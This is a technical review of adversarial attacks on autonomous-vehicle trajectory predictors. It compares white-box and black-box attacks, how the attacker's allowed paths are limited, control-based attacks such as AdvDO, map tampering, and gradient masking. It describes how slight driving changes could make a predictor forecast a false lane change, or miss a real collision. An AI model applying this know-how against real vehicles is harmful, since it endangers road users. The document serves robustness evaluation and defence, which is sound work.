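# Black-box attacks on trajectory prediction models, and whether white-box robustness results carry over to them

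## What a trajectory predictor does and what its attacker can know

A trajectory predictor is a model that takes the recent positions of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around an automated vehicle and forecasts where they will be over the next few seconds. Today it is almost always a neural network. The vehicle's planning software uses these forecasts to decide whether to brake, yield or change lane. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that makes the output wrong. A trajectory predictor's input includes the paths of nearby cars, so an attacker can make this change by driving an ordinary car.

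Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), who say they were the first to attack trajectory predictors under real-world constraints, constructed an example from a recorded scene in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. An automated vehicle is in the left lane, and another car is driving straight beside it in the right lane. The predictor correctly forecasts that the car will continue straight. In the attack, the car stays in its lane but changes speed slightly and strays from its original path by a few tens of centimetres in places. From this altered history, the predictor forecasts that the car will move left, across the automated vehicle's path. They found that the planner would brake for this lane change, which never happens, harder than its own settings allow in normal driving. A vehicle following closely could then hit the automated vehicle from behind.

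A robustness evaluation measures how wrong a model's forecast can become when an attacker chooses the input path to make it wrong. Most evaluations use a white-box attack, which has full access to the model and follows its gradients, the derivatives of the error with respect to each input coordinate. A black-box attack has no access to the model's parameters or gradients. How well white-box results predict robustness to a black-box attacker depends on what the evaluation measures and what the attacker knows.

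### From positions to an error in metres

At each time step, the predictor receives the last $L_I$ positions of every road user in view, sometimes with a map, and predicts their positions for the next $L_O$ time steps. Some predictors return a single path for each road user, while others return several possible futures with a probability for each, since a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight.

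Write $p_i$ for the forecast position of one car at future step $i$ and $s_i$ for its true position. The two standard measures are the average displacement error and the final displacement error:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{L_O}\sum_{i=1}^{L_O} \lVert p_i - s_i \rVert_2, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert p_{L_O} - s_{L_O} \rVert_2 .$$

The attack alters the car's history, but the evaluator normally still takes the true future positions from the original recording and compares the new forecast with them.

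Neither measure distinguishes a forecast that is wrong to the left from one that is wrong to the right, and an attacker who wants to fake a lane change cares about little else. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a signed deviation in a chosen direction:

$$D = \frac{1}{L_O}\sum_{i=1}^{L_O} (p_i - s_i)^{\top} r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is a unit vector pointing left, right, forward or backward relative to the car's true direction of travel. They approximate that direction by the step from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$. The last term of the sum thus needs a true position one step beyond the end of the forecast, and an evaluator whose recording stops earlier must reuse the previous direction.

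A three-step forecast with invented numbers shows how the measures relate. The car drives straight along the first coordinate, and the second coordinate is the distance in metres to the car's left.

| Step | True position (m) | Forecast position (m) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5.0, 0.0) | (5.0, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (10.0, 0.0) | (10.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (15.0, 0.0) | (16.2, 1.6) | 2.0 |

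The ADE is (0.3 + 1.0 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.1 m and the FDE is 2.0 m. The deviation to the left is (0.3 + 0.8 + 1.6) / 3 = 0.9 m, so the deviation to the right is −0.9 m. The forward deviation is 0.6 m. Zhang and colleagues describe ADE in words as an average root-mean-square error, and so do Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *DTP-Attack*, although the formula in *DTP-Attack* averages plain distances, as above. A literal root mean square over the three steps would give 1.30 m, so anyone comparing figures across papers should check the code first.

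Signed deviations to the left and right also cancel when averaged over scenes. In Zhang and colleagues' unattacked scenes from one urban dataset, a predictor called GRIP++ has a mean ADE of 1.97 m but a mean leftward deviation of about minus one centimetre. A rise in the mean signed deviation under attack is therefore fairly clear evidence that the attack pushes forecasts in one direction. Zhang and colleagues take 1.85 m, half a lane width in their data, as the average deviation beyond which the forecast probably ends in another lane and changes what the vehicle does.

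Two further measures count failures. The miss rate is the share of forecasts that stray from the true path by more than a set distance, often 2 m, measured either at the last step or at the step with the largest error. The off-road rate is the share of forecast paths that leave the drivable area. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) use both because they find ADE and FDE too coarse for judging an attack, as a large average error need not lead to a collision or any other specific consequence.

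These rates are hard to interpret without their definitions, which papers often omit. Li and colleagues report a miss rate of 16% for GRIP++ on unattacked scenes from the nuScenes dataset, with a mean FDE of 10.3 m. If their threshold were 2 m, 84% of the forecasts would end within 2 m of the truth, and the errors in the rest would have to average about 54 m to bring the mean up to 10.3 m. Errors that large are hard to believe for a six-second forecast in city traffic, so they probably used a looser threshold, which they do not state. They also give off-road rates for Apolloscape, which Zhang and colleagues list as having no map, without explaining what they used as the drivable area.

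Some predictors output several possible paths, each with a probability. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues keep only the most probable path, while many benchmarks score whichever of the top few paths is closest to the truth. If an attack only reorders the probabilities, so that a wrong path ranks first but the right one stays among the top few, it looks severe under the first rule and harmless under the second. The appropriate rule depends on how the planner uses the predicted paths.

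### The predictors and the recordings

A handful of predictors recur throughout this literature:

- FQA (short for fuzzy query attention) takes positions alone and returns one path. Zhang and colleagues observe that its forecasts depend mainly on the last two positions.
- GRIP++ takes positions and headings, represents the interaction between road users as a graph, and returns one path.
- Trajectron++ also uses a graph, adds vehicle dynamics, and returns several paths with probabilities.
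- Trajectron++ with map is the same model with a map of the road as an additional input.
- AgentFormer is a transformer in which one road user's state at one moment can act directly on another's state at a later moment.
- Social-GAN, designed for pedestrians, samples several futures from a generative adversarial network.

Most of the scenes come from three datasets. The settings below are from Zhang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues use the same settings for the two urban datasets.

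| Dataset | Traffic | Map | Sampling rate | History | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | urban | yes | 2 Hz | 4 steps (2 s) | 12 steps (6 s) |
| Apolloscape | urban | no | 2 Hz | 6 steps (3 s) | 6 steps (3 s) |
| NGSIM | highway | no | 5 Hz | 15 steps (3 s) | 25 steps (5 s) |

Errors in metres are not comparable between these rows, because a six-second forecast drifts further than a three-second one even without an attacker. GRIP++ has an unattacked FDE of about 10 m on nuScenes and about 3 m on Apolloscape. The histories are also very short. An attacker who alters one car's path on nuScenes chooses four points in the plane, or eight numbers, whereas an attacker on an image classifier can change many thousands of pixels. Both groups test on 100 randomly chosen scenes per dataset, so a difference of a few percentage points between two success rates could easily be due to chance.

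All of these predictors date from between 2018 and 2021, and AgentFormer is the only transformer among them. In 2023, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli's *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* already described transformers as the more recent design and vector maps as the dominant way to encode the road. Attack research has been slow to adopt these designs, and Li and colleagues, writing in March 2026, still test only GRIP++ and Trajectron++. Most attack results therefore describe models older than those now in use, and the differences in design could make newer models more or less robust. A model that reads the lane geometry may depend less on a neighbour's last few positions, but a model with richer interactions between road users gives one altered path more ways to influence the output.

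### What the attacker can know

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker gets from the model. The scheme comes from work on classifiers, which return labels and confidence scores, so it needs some adjustment for trajectory predictors, which return coordinates.

An attacker who has the full model, including its architecture and trained weights, can compute gradients and run a white-box attack. An attacker who has only the numerical outputs can run a score-based attack, which means submitting an altered history, calculating the error in the forecast positions and trying again. The predictor doesn't output this score, so the attacker calculates it from the forecast and the car's true future, which the attacker largely controls by driving the car.

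With still less access, the attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded. An attack that relies on this feedback is called decision-based. An attacker with no access to the target is limited to a transfer attack. The attacker computes the altered path on another model, the surrogate, and hopes that it also works on the target.

The third level is less distinct in practice than its definition suggests. *DTP-Attack* defines the yes-or-no answer as 1 if the ADE, or another chosen error, exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Computing this answer requires the full forecast in coordinates and the true future. The decision-based search uses less information than a score-based attack, but an attacker running it in this form would need the same access to the predictor.

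An attacker on the road could obtain everything about one system, because Baidu publishes the code of its Apollo driving software. Zhang and colleagues reproduced their attack in simulation against Apollo 6.0 and the predictor it contains. A closed commercial system gives an attacker less access than a cloud service does, although Yan and Yin describe most automated driving systems as black-box services of the kind that cloud companies offer. A cloud service returns an output to anyone who sends it an input, whereas a car's predictor runs on board and its forecasts normally stay there. To read them, an attacker would have to buy a vehicle and extract them from its computer, or find an insider or a leak.

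Anyone in the next lane can see whether the car brakes, which gives a yes-or-no answer, but a noisy one because a planner has many reasons to brake. Attacks by query also need many answers. Li and colleagues allow each attack 1,000 queries per scene, and nobody can restage the same few seconds of traffic a thousand times on a public road. These attacks are therefore realistic mainly for somebody who already has a working copy of the software and can run it offline, and who can often get the weights too. An attacker without a copy has to use a surrogate model. This suggests that full access and no access are the most likely situations outside a laboratory, and that the two levels in between matter most as test methods.

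Attackers also differ in what they know about the surrounding traffic. The attacker has to compute its path before driving it, and the forecast depends partly on where other road users will be in the meantime. Cao and colleagues give their attacker the true past and future trajectories of every road user. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker that had to forecast the surrounding traffic. In 75 Apolloscape scenes, its attack on GRIP++ produced 95% of the error achieved when the attacker knew the traffic's true future. Their explanation is that the forecast depends mostly on the attacking car's own path. This attacker still had the full model, and the test covers one predictor on one dataset, but it suggests that imperfect knowledge of the traffic doesn't weaken the attack much.

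Cao and colleagues justify assuming full access by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The rule is sensible for a defender because a single leak can expose the weights, and a vehicle stays on the road for years. But a test with full access does not necessarily find the worst case. An attacker with full access can run any attack available to a weaker attacker, but a particular gradient-based attack may get stuck where a cruder search would have continued, and some predictors contain steps through which no gradient passes. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a second attack that needs only the model's outputs. Developers with full access to their own model have the same reason to run black-box attacks.

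### Four questions hidden in "do white-box results transfer?"

People in this field use "transfer" to mean at least four different things, and they regularly take evidence for one as evidence for another.

In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) tested whether paths altered to fool one predictor also fool others. They computed small changes to paths on one predictor and fed the altered paths to other predictors, which then also forecast collisions. They interpreted this as a sign that the models share defects. The number of successes in such a test depends on how success is defined, and it will be high if any increase in error counts.

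Transfer can also be measured by how much of the error carries over. Suppose an attack computed on model A raises A's ADE from 2 m to 8 m, and the same paths raise model B's ADE from 2 m to 5 m. Zhang and colleagues divide the error on the target by the error on the source, which here gives 5/8, or about 63%. One could also divide the increases, 3 m by 6 m, and get 50%. The choice matters most when an attack fails. If B's forecasts had not changed at all, the first score would still be 2/8, or 25%, while the second would be 0. Zhang and colleagues average their ratio over six measures, four of which are signed and are near zero before the attack on Apolloscape, the dataset they tested on, so their score for a failed attack would be lower than 25% but still above zero.

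Someone choosing between predictors may care only about how they rank, and an attack can change the ranking. Without an attack, Trajectron++ is the most accurate of the three models Zhang and colleagues tested on Apolloscape, with an ADE of 1.31 m, and FQA is the least accurate at 2.37 m. Under their white-box attack, FQA is the most accurate at 5.64 m, followed by Trajectron++ at 7.11 m and GRIP++ at 7.14 m. A black-box attack might produce the same order even if it caused smaller errors, as long as the errors shrank in proportion. But only 3 cm separates Trajectron++ and GRIP++, so an attack slightly more effective against one of them could reverse their places.

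The last question is whether the gain from a defence carries over to black-box attacks. Suppose a developer trains a predictor on attacked paths, or smooths the histories before the predictor receives them, and the white-box error falls by a third. A wrong assumption about the black-box error does the most harm here, because a defence can lower the white-box error in two ways. It can remove the harmful paths, or it can spoil the gradients that the white-box attack uses to find them. In the second case the harmful paths remain, and an attacker who uses no gradients may still find them.

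The first two questions concern what one set of altered paths does to a second model. The ranking and the defence concern whether a conclusion drawn from one kind of attack holds under another, possibly on the same model. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing about whether a defence is sound from a high success rate between models. If anything, a high rate is a reason for concern, because an attacker without access to the model has a fair chance of succeeding.

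### How much the field has tested

Yan and Yin write in their April 2025 review that much of the work on attacks against trajectory prediction still focuses on the white-box setting, and they call for more attention to the black-box setting. They support this claim with a short paragraph and don't count the studies. They also have a stake in the matter, since both co-wrote *DTP-Attack*, which appeared a year later.

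A larger and newer survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), only appears to contradict them. It describes five white-box and eight black-box attacks on what it calls trajectory planning, but that heading covers both the predictor and the planner, which decides where the automated vehicle itself should go. Most of the eight target the planner, generating difficult traffic situations to test whether the vehicle crashes. Only one of the eight descriptions names trajectory predictors as the target, and that attack corrupts the map instead of a car's path. The survey also misses some black-box attacks on predictors. It omits *DTP-Attack* and lists Zhang and colleagues' work only under white-box attacks, although that work also contains a black-box attack and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues had counted it under both.

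With these corrections, Yan and Yin's judgement holds for predictors in the narrow sense. Only a few black-box attacks alter a car's recent path to make the forecast less accurate, and those of Zhang and colleagues and of *DTP-Attack* have two target models in common. There is also no agreed standard for running such a test. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) ends by calling on the field to discuss what requirements an attack must meet before it can become a regular part of evaluating predictors.

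## Setting the limits on the attacker's trajectory

Any robustness test has to limit what the attacker may do. If a car's recorded history jumps 30 m sideways between two samples, every predictor will forecast badly, and the test reveals nothing. The feasible set is the set of all altered trajectories that the evaluation allows. Write $H$ for the recorded history, $\Delta$ for the attacker's change to it, $\mathcal{C}$ for the feasible set and $E$ for the chosen error, such as the ADE. A robustness test tries to find

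$$E^{*}(\mathcal{C}) = \max_{H+\Delta \,\in\, \mathcal{C}} E(H+\Delta).$$

An attack returns one path from the set, so the error it causes is a lower bound on $E^{*}$.

Attacks with different limits on the allowed paths solve different maximization problems. If attack A causes an error of 5 m and attack B an error of 3 m, A may search better, or it may just have looser limits. The comparison is still informative if B was allowed every path that A was, because B could then have returned A's path but didn't find it. Comparisons between white-box and black-box attacks often use mismatched limits because each attack tends to have its own built into its search code. A safer approach is to check the finished paths from both attacks with the same separate function and count any rejected path as a failed attack.

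### Limits from dataset statistics

The attack by Zhang and colleagues changes the recorded positions directly, moving each by at most 1 m. Lanes in their data are about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m, so a car in the middle of its lane has 1 m to spare on each side. The attack also limits the car's speed, its acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate at which both accelerations change. Each of these must stay within three standard deviations of its mean over the test trajectories. The check includes three recorded points before and after the altered stretch, so that the altered path joins the real one smoothly.

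When the search produces a change $\Delta$ that breaks a limit, the attack multiplies the whole change by the largest factor $\theta$ between 0 and 1 for which the trajectory $H + \theta\Delta$ satisfies every limit.

A car travelling at a steady 10 m/s, sampled twice a second as in nuScenes, has positions 5 m apart. If the search tries moving one position 0.8 m forward and leaving the others unchanged, the car would cover 5.8 m in one half-second and 4.2 m in the next. Its speed would go from 10 to 11.6 to 8.4 and back to 10 m/s, which requires accelerations of 3.2, −6.4 and 3.2 m/s². The limits below are the ones Zhang and colleagues give for nuScenes, treated here as symmetric around zero.

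| Quantity | Largest value in the proposal | Limit | Largest θ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0.8 m | 1 m | 1 |
| Speed | 11.6 m/s | 17.2 m/s | 1 |
| Acceleration along the road | 6.4 m/s² | 2.55 m/s² | 0.40 |
| Rate of change of that acceleration | 19.2 m/s³ | 3.91 m/s³ | 0.20 |

The strictest limit sets $\theta$ to 0.20, which shrinks the shift from 0.8 m to 0.16 m. Because $\theta$ multiplies every change in the proposal, a gentle sideways drift added to the proposal would also have shrunk by four fifths, even if it broke no limit. The method is simple, but it doesn't find the permitted path closest to the proposal, and one coordinate that breaks a limit can shrink useful changes to the others.

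Limits based on statistics also change with the dataset. The largest permitted acceleration along the road is 1.5 m/s² on the highway recordings of NGSIM, 2.6 m/s² on nuScenes and 9.9 m/s² on Apolloscape, which is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. Zhang and colleagues used Apolloscape, the dataset with the loosest limits, for both their comparison of white-box and black-box attacks and their transfer test.

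The 1 m bound is also a choice. On Apolloscape, the white-box attack raises the ADE by 239% with a bound of 1 m and by 86% with a bound of 0.2 m, so a bound one fifth as large still produces more than a third of the increase. Readers can't see this when the error is reported at a single bound, and reporting it at several takes little extra work.

### Limits on acceleration and steering

Cao and colleagues object that limits based on dataset statistics allow motion no car could perform, since the largest acceleration in nuScenes is above 20 m/s² and a top sports car manages about 10 m/s². This objection doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues, who don't use the maximum in the data and whose limit for nuScenes is only 2.55 m/s².

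Two other parts of the objection are stronger. Positions half a second apart are too sparse for a good estimate of acceleration or curvature, and the earlier attack doesn't limit curvature, which depends directly on how far the wheels turn. Lateral acceleration equals $v^2\kappa$, where $v$ is the speed and $\kappa$ the curvature, so a limit on it barely restricts steering at low speed. With the nuScenes limit of 0.94 m/s², a car at 10 m/s cannot turn with a radius below 107 m. At 1 m/s the same limit permits a radius of 1.1 m, whereas an ordinary car needs about 5 m. Below roughly 8 km/h, a limit on lateral acceleration alone allows turns that an ordinary car can't make.

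AdvDO, the attack that Cao and colleagues built in response, searches over the driver's controls instead of the positions. It starts by reconstructing a dense path. It joins the recorded positions with straight lines, computes the acceleration and curvature along them, and adjusts both until the path is drivable and still passes close to the recorded positions. The attack then changes acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$ at each small time step, and a kinematic bicycle model turns them back into positions. This model treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel, so that it can only move in the direction it points. With heading $\psi$ and time step $\Delta t$,

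$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t,$$
$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t\cos\psi_t\,\Delta t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + v_t\sin\psi_t\,\Delta t .$$

Every step is differentiable, so the attack can compute the gradient of the forecast error with respect to the controls. Acceleration and curvature have hard bounds based on real vehicles. The attack's objective also penalizes coming close to other road users and straying from the original path.

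Cao and colleagues tested four predictors on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. They ran Zhang and colleagues' attack as published, a corrected version with realistic bounds and a curvature limit, and two variants of AdvDO. The table gives the ADE in metres.

| Predictor | No attack | Earlier attack | Earlier attack, corrected | AdvDO, end fixed | AdvDO, start fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
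| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

For AgentFormer with map, 10% of the paths from the earlier attack break the curvature limit. Correcting the limits removes these paths and nearly all of the attack's effect. If the infeasible paths alone explained the drop in error from 2.34 to 1.88 m, they would have had to add about 4.6 m each on average. The tighter limits probably also made the shrinking step restrict the other 90% of paths.

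All the attacks in the table are white-box, and each takes 30 gradient steps. Somebody who ran only the corrected version of the earlier attack would conclude that an attacker can add only 5 cm to AgentFormer's error and that the model is robust. AdvDO adds 40 cm or 156 cm to the same model's error on the same scenes. Even with full access to the gradients, how robust a predictor appears depends heavily on how the attack parameterises its search. A likely reason is that few position changes give a drivable path, so most steps run into a limit and shrink. A search over controls can keep moving, because nearly any combination within the bounds gives a drivable path.

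### Why the comparison is not like for like

The two variants of AdvDO fix the car's state at different moments. *Opt-init* fixes it at the start of the history, so changes accumulate and the car can reach the present with a different position, speed and heading. *Opt-end* fixes the present state, so the attacker can only change how the car got there. Predictors rely heavily on the present state, which explains most of the gap between 2.23 and 3.39 m.

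Part of the larger figure may arise because the attacker's car has changed its motion, rather than because the predictor is wrong. Suppose the attacker accelerates gently, at 0.67 m/s², over the 1.5 seconds that the four recorded positions span. The car ends up 0.75 m ahead of its recorded position and 1 m/s faster. A predictor that assumes constant speed will then forecast positions further along the road, raising its ADE against the recorded future by 4 m over six seconds. But if the car continues at its new speed, the forecast is right. To return to the recorded path within half a second, the car would have to brake at 10 m/s². Cao and colleagues don't report how much of the error with a fixed start arises this way.

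Zhang and colleagues never allow a deviation above 1 m, whereas AdvDO only penalises deviation. The published formula and weight give a penalty of about 0.08 for a deviation of 1 m and 0.16 for 2 m, on a scale where one extra metre of ADE counts as 1. If the formula applies to a single distance, a second metre of deviation raises the attack's score once it adds 9 cm of error. AdvDO seems to make little use of this freedom, since its paths lie closer to the originals on average than those of the earlier attack. Cao and colleagues also ran the earlier attack for 30 steps, while Zhang and colleagues ran it for up to 100.

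The variant with a fixed end gives better evidence because it leaves the attacker less freedom at the moment that matters most. It still adds eight times as much error to AgentFormer with map as the corrected earlier attack does. Looser limits can hardly explain that difference, so most of it must come from the search.

Cao and colleagues also asked five licensed drivers to look at 50 of their altered paths. On average, the drivers judged that 2.2 of the 50 broke traffic rules. The panel is small, but it can detect violations that a bicycle model cannot, because the model does not include traffic rules.

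### Joining the altered path to the recorded future

In *SA-Attack*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) criticise AdvDO because its paths drift from the original and meet the recorded future at an unnatural angle or speed. Their own white-box attack alters positions in two stages. It first tries 20 random changes to the history and improves each by following the gradient, keeping the deviation within 1 m but not limiting the dynamics. It then joins the best result to the recorded states just before and after it, and a simulated car drives along this reference path. The car steers towards a point that is further ahead at higher speeds, and it can change its curvature only gradually.

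The resulting paths are gentle, with no acceleration above 1.8 m/s². In Yin and colleagues' re-implementation of Zhang and colleagues' attack, about 10% of the paths exceed 6 m/s². This contrast is doubtful, because if these paths come from nuScenes, where Yin and colleagues compared the two attacks, the published limits of 2.55 and 0.94 m/s² should have ruled out anything near 6 m/s². The re-implementation may therefore have used looser limits or measured acceleration differently.

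SA-Attack raises the ADE of Trajectron++ with map on nuScenes from 1.99 to 5.34 m. Yin and colleagues report that it clearly beats the earlier attack on both versions of Trajectron++ and roughly equals it on GRIP++. However, the gradient search ends before the simulated car drives the path, so the attack doesn't correct for what the driving smooths away. A search that included the driving stage might find larger errors, so these results may understate the worst case.

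*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus et al., 2025) presents a white-box attack that alters the future path as well as the past. Like AdvDO, it searches over acceleration and curvature. At each step, it can change the acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and the curvature by at most 0.05 per metre, and the turning radius can't fall below 5 m. A penalty that grows without limit keeps the car within 0.9 m of its original path. The altered past and future form one continuous drive, so the attacker cannot use a history that makes the intended manoeuvre impossible.

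Trajectron++ was tested on 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, sampled ten times a second. The model takes 1.2 seconds of history as input and predicts the next 1.2 seconds. All four attacks below try to maximise the average displacement error (ADE).

| Attack | ADE (m) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| Positions, no limits on dynamics | 4.045 | 53.4 |
| Positions, limits from dataset statistics | 3.073 | 49.4 |
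| Controls, past only | 1.030 | 1.7 |
| Controls, with the future constrained | 0.250 | 0.9 |

An average acceleration of 49 m/s² is five times gravity, so the dataset statistics hardly restrict the attack here. Schumann and colleagues attribute this to collisions in the recordings, whose extreme values loosen the limits. A higher sampling rate makes the problem worse. Moving a single position by 20 cm changes the acceleration by up to 1.6 m/s² at two samples a second, but by up to 40 m/s² at ten, so a limit on deviation that looks strict on nuScenes does almost nothing to keep a path drivable at a higher rate. Li and colleagues say their decision-based attack has the advantage of needing no manually specified constraints, but without a stated feasible set, nobody can compare its errors with these.

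Under the limits in the last row, an attack aimed at the FDE raised the ADE to 0.581 m, more than twice the 0.250 m reached by the attack aimed at the ADE itself. The 0.250 m figure therefore understates the worst case, because the white-box search missed a larger error even with the right objective.

Constraining the future path also solves only part of the problem, because the constraint measures the distance to the original line of travel, so the car may still arrive early or late. According to the published formula, the ADE compares the forecast with the recorded future, not the altered one. A change of speed can therefore count as an error even when the forecast matches what the car does. Scoring against the altered future would avoid this. Schumann and colleagues also state that earlier methods constrain only past states, which overlooks the recorded points that Zhang and colleagues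 include in their check.

An attacker who controls the car's future path can mount a different kind of attack, hiding a collision the car is about to cause. The altered path collided with the automated vehicle in about 72% of the attacks on the controls, but the predictor forecast a collision in only about 2%. The ADE stayed near its unattacked value, so an evaluation based on ADE alone would have missed the attack. However, the history changed by only 2 to 3 cm on average, so much of the danger may come from what the driver does after the forecast, which no predictor could infer from the history.

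The control-based attack is already in use elsewhere, for instance in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026).

### Altering the map instead of the path

Some attacks change the map that the predictor uses, not the path of any car. *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, by Zheng, Ying and colleagues, assumes an attacker who can break into the server from which the vehicle downloads its map and edit the data there. The attacker also needs the model's parameters for the white-box version, or the ability to run the model and read its forecasts for the black-box version, but doesn't have to drive near the victim.

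The feasible set depends on how the model stores the map. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer take it as an image of 100 by 100 pixels. The attack may either change every pixel value by up to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, or flip up to 50 pixels. The small changes do more damage, but such maps often contain only zeros and ones, in which case rounding would erase those changes. PGP and LaPred store lanes as lists of coordinates, and the attack may shift each coordinate by up to 1 unit, presumably a metre. The errors below are in metres, for the closest of ten forecasts. For the two image-based models, the white-box column gives the errors from flipping pixels.

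| Predictor | Map format | No attack | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | image | 2.37 | 3.45 | 2.71 |
| AgentFormer | image | 1.45 | 2.31 | 1.70 |
| PGP | coordinates | 0.94 | 1.61 | 1.26 |
| LaPred | coordinates | 1.22 | 1.73 | 1.41 |

The black-box attack adds less error in every row. On coordinate maps, both attacks have the same limits, so the gap shows that the black-box search is weaker. The black-box attack adds about half as much error as the white-box attack on PGP and just over a third as much on LaPred. On image maps, however, the white-box attack may flip any 50 pixels, while the black-box attack of Zheng and colleagues may only change pixels inside two small rectangles. The gap there reflects both a weaker search and a smaller set of allowed changes, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

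Related work changes the shape of the road instead of the attacker's trajectory. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) reshape the road in recorded scenes under physical constraints, and can make predictors forecast a car leaving the road in more than 60% of the scenes. Finding such a scene requires at least being able to run the predictor on altered scenes. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) applies a benchmark of this kind to two transformer predictors, but averages over several types and degrees of bend rather than searching for the worst one. On nuScenes, the off-road score rises from 1.93 to 4.69 for Autobots and from 2.73 to 8.89 for Wayformer. An attacker can't bend a real road, so these scores measure how well a predictor performs on unfamiliar roads, and an evaluation should report them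 separately from errors that another driver can cause.

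## Running the white-box test and checking its gradients

A white-box test searches the feasible set, the paths the attacker may drive, for one that causes a large prediction error. Most white-box attacks on predictors search with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the altered path a small step in the direction that increases the error fastest and then returns it to the feasible set. The search can stop well short of the worst path, and its output doesn't show when this has happened.

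### Projected gradient descent on a trajectory

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the general form of the search. For a change $\Delta$ to the history $H$, one step is

$$\Delta^{(k+1)} = P_{\mathcal{C}}\!\left(\Delta^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla_{\Delta} E\big(H+\Delta^{(k)}\big)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ replaces a change that breaks a limit with the nearest permitted one. The search climbs, but the name says "descent" because most code minimises a loss, here the negative of the error.

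Zhang and colleagues run it on a trajectory as follows:

1. Start from a random change to the history.
2. Shrink the change by the factor $\theta$ until the path satisfies every limit.
3. Run the predictor on the altered history and compute the loss.
4. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each altered coordinate.
5. Update the change with Adam, a standard optimiser that takes steps of roughly equal size in every coordinate.
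6. Go back to step 2, up to 100 times, and keep the path with the largest error.

Shrinking takes the place of the exact projection $P_{\mathcal{C}}$, and this can matter a great deal. Take a predictor that extends the car's last movement for 12 steps, a crude stand-in for FQA, whose forecasts depend mainly on the last two positions. The car drives straight, the recording has two samples a second and four past positions, and the attacker wants the forecast to drift left. Write $u$ for the leftward shift of the second-to-last position and $v$ for that of the last one. The forecast at step $i$ then lies $v + i(v-u)$ to the left, and the mean leftward deviation is

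$$D = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12}\big(v + i(v-u)\big) = 7.5\,v - 6.5\,u .$$

The derivatives are 7.5 and −6.5, so the attack moves the last position left and the one before it right. Moving each by 10 cm gives a deviation of 1.4 m. But the lateral acceleration in this zigzag changes at up to 4.8 m/s³, above Zhang and colleagues' nuScenes limit of 1.07 m/s³. Multiplying the shifts by $\theta = 0.22$ reduces them to 2.2 cm and the deviation to 0.31 m. The next step produces the same zigzag, which is scaled back to the same size, so the search stays at 0.31 m.

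The feasible set contains a worse path, which shifts the first three positions to the right by 1.7, 6.7 and 3.3 cm and the last one to the left by 3.3 cm. It satisfies the same limits because it swings more gradually, and it produces a deviation of 0.46 m. The gradient doesn't lead to it because the forecast doesn't depend on the first two positions, so their derivatives are zero. Moving them helps only by making the path smoother, which the loss doesn't measure. The attack would need a lucky random start to find this path.

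### What a better black-box result proves

An attacker with full access can ignore the gradients and run any search that needs only the model's outputs. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of all search methods that use only outputs, $\mathcal{W}$ the set of all methods that may use anything in the model, and $E_A$ the error that method $A$ reaches on a given scene. Every method in $\mathcal{B}$ is also in $\mathcal{W}$, so

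$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{B}} E_A \;\le\; \max_{A \in \mathcal{W}} E_A \;\le\; E^{*}(\mathcal{C}).$$

The worst case under white-box attack is therefore at least as bad as under black-box attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) rely on this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* when they write that a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the other way round.

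The inequality is about the best possible white-box attack, and an evaluator runs a particular one. Its result is only a lower bound, $E_{\mathrm{PGD}} \le E^{*}(\mathcal{C})$. The same holds for a particular black-box attack, and nothing fixes which of the two results is larger. If the black-box attack reaches the larger error, then

$$E^{*}(\mathcal{C}) \;\ge\; E_{\mathrm{black}} \;>\; E_{\mathrm{PGD}},$$

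and the gradient attack has missed a worse path that it was free to choose.

Carlini and colleagues call such a result "strong evidence for gradient masking", meaning that the model's gradients don't lead to the harmful inputs. This is a reasonable inference for the image classifiers they have in mind, because the usual limit applies to each pixel separately and clipping the pixel values returns an image to the feasible set exactly. The step that returns a trajectory to the feasible set can fail too. In the example above, a search that tried random shifts of all four positions could reach 0.46 m and beat PGD even though every derivative was correct. A better black-box result on a predictor therefore proves that the gradient search failed, but further tests are needed to find out why.

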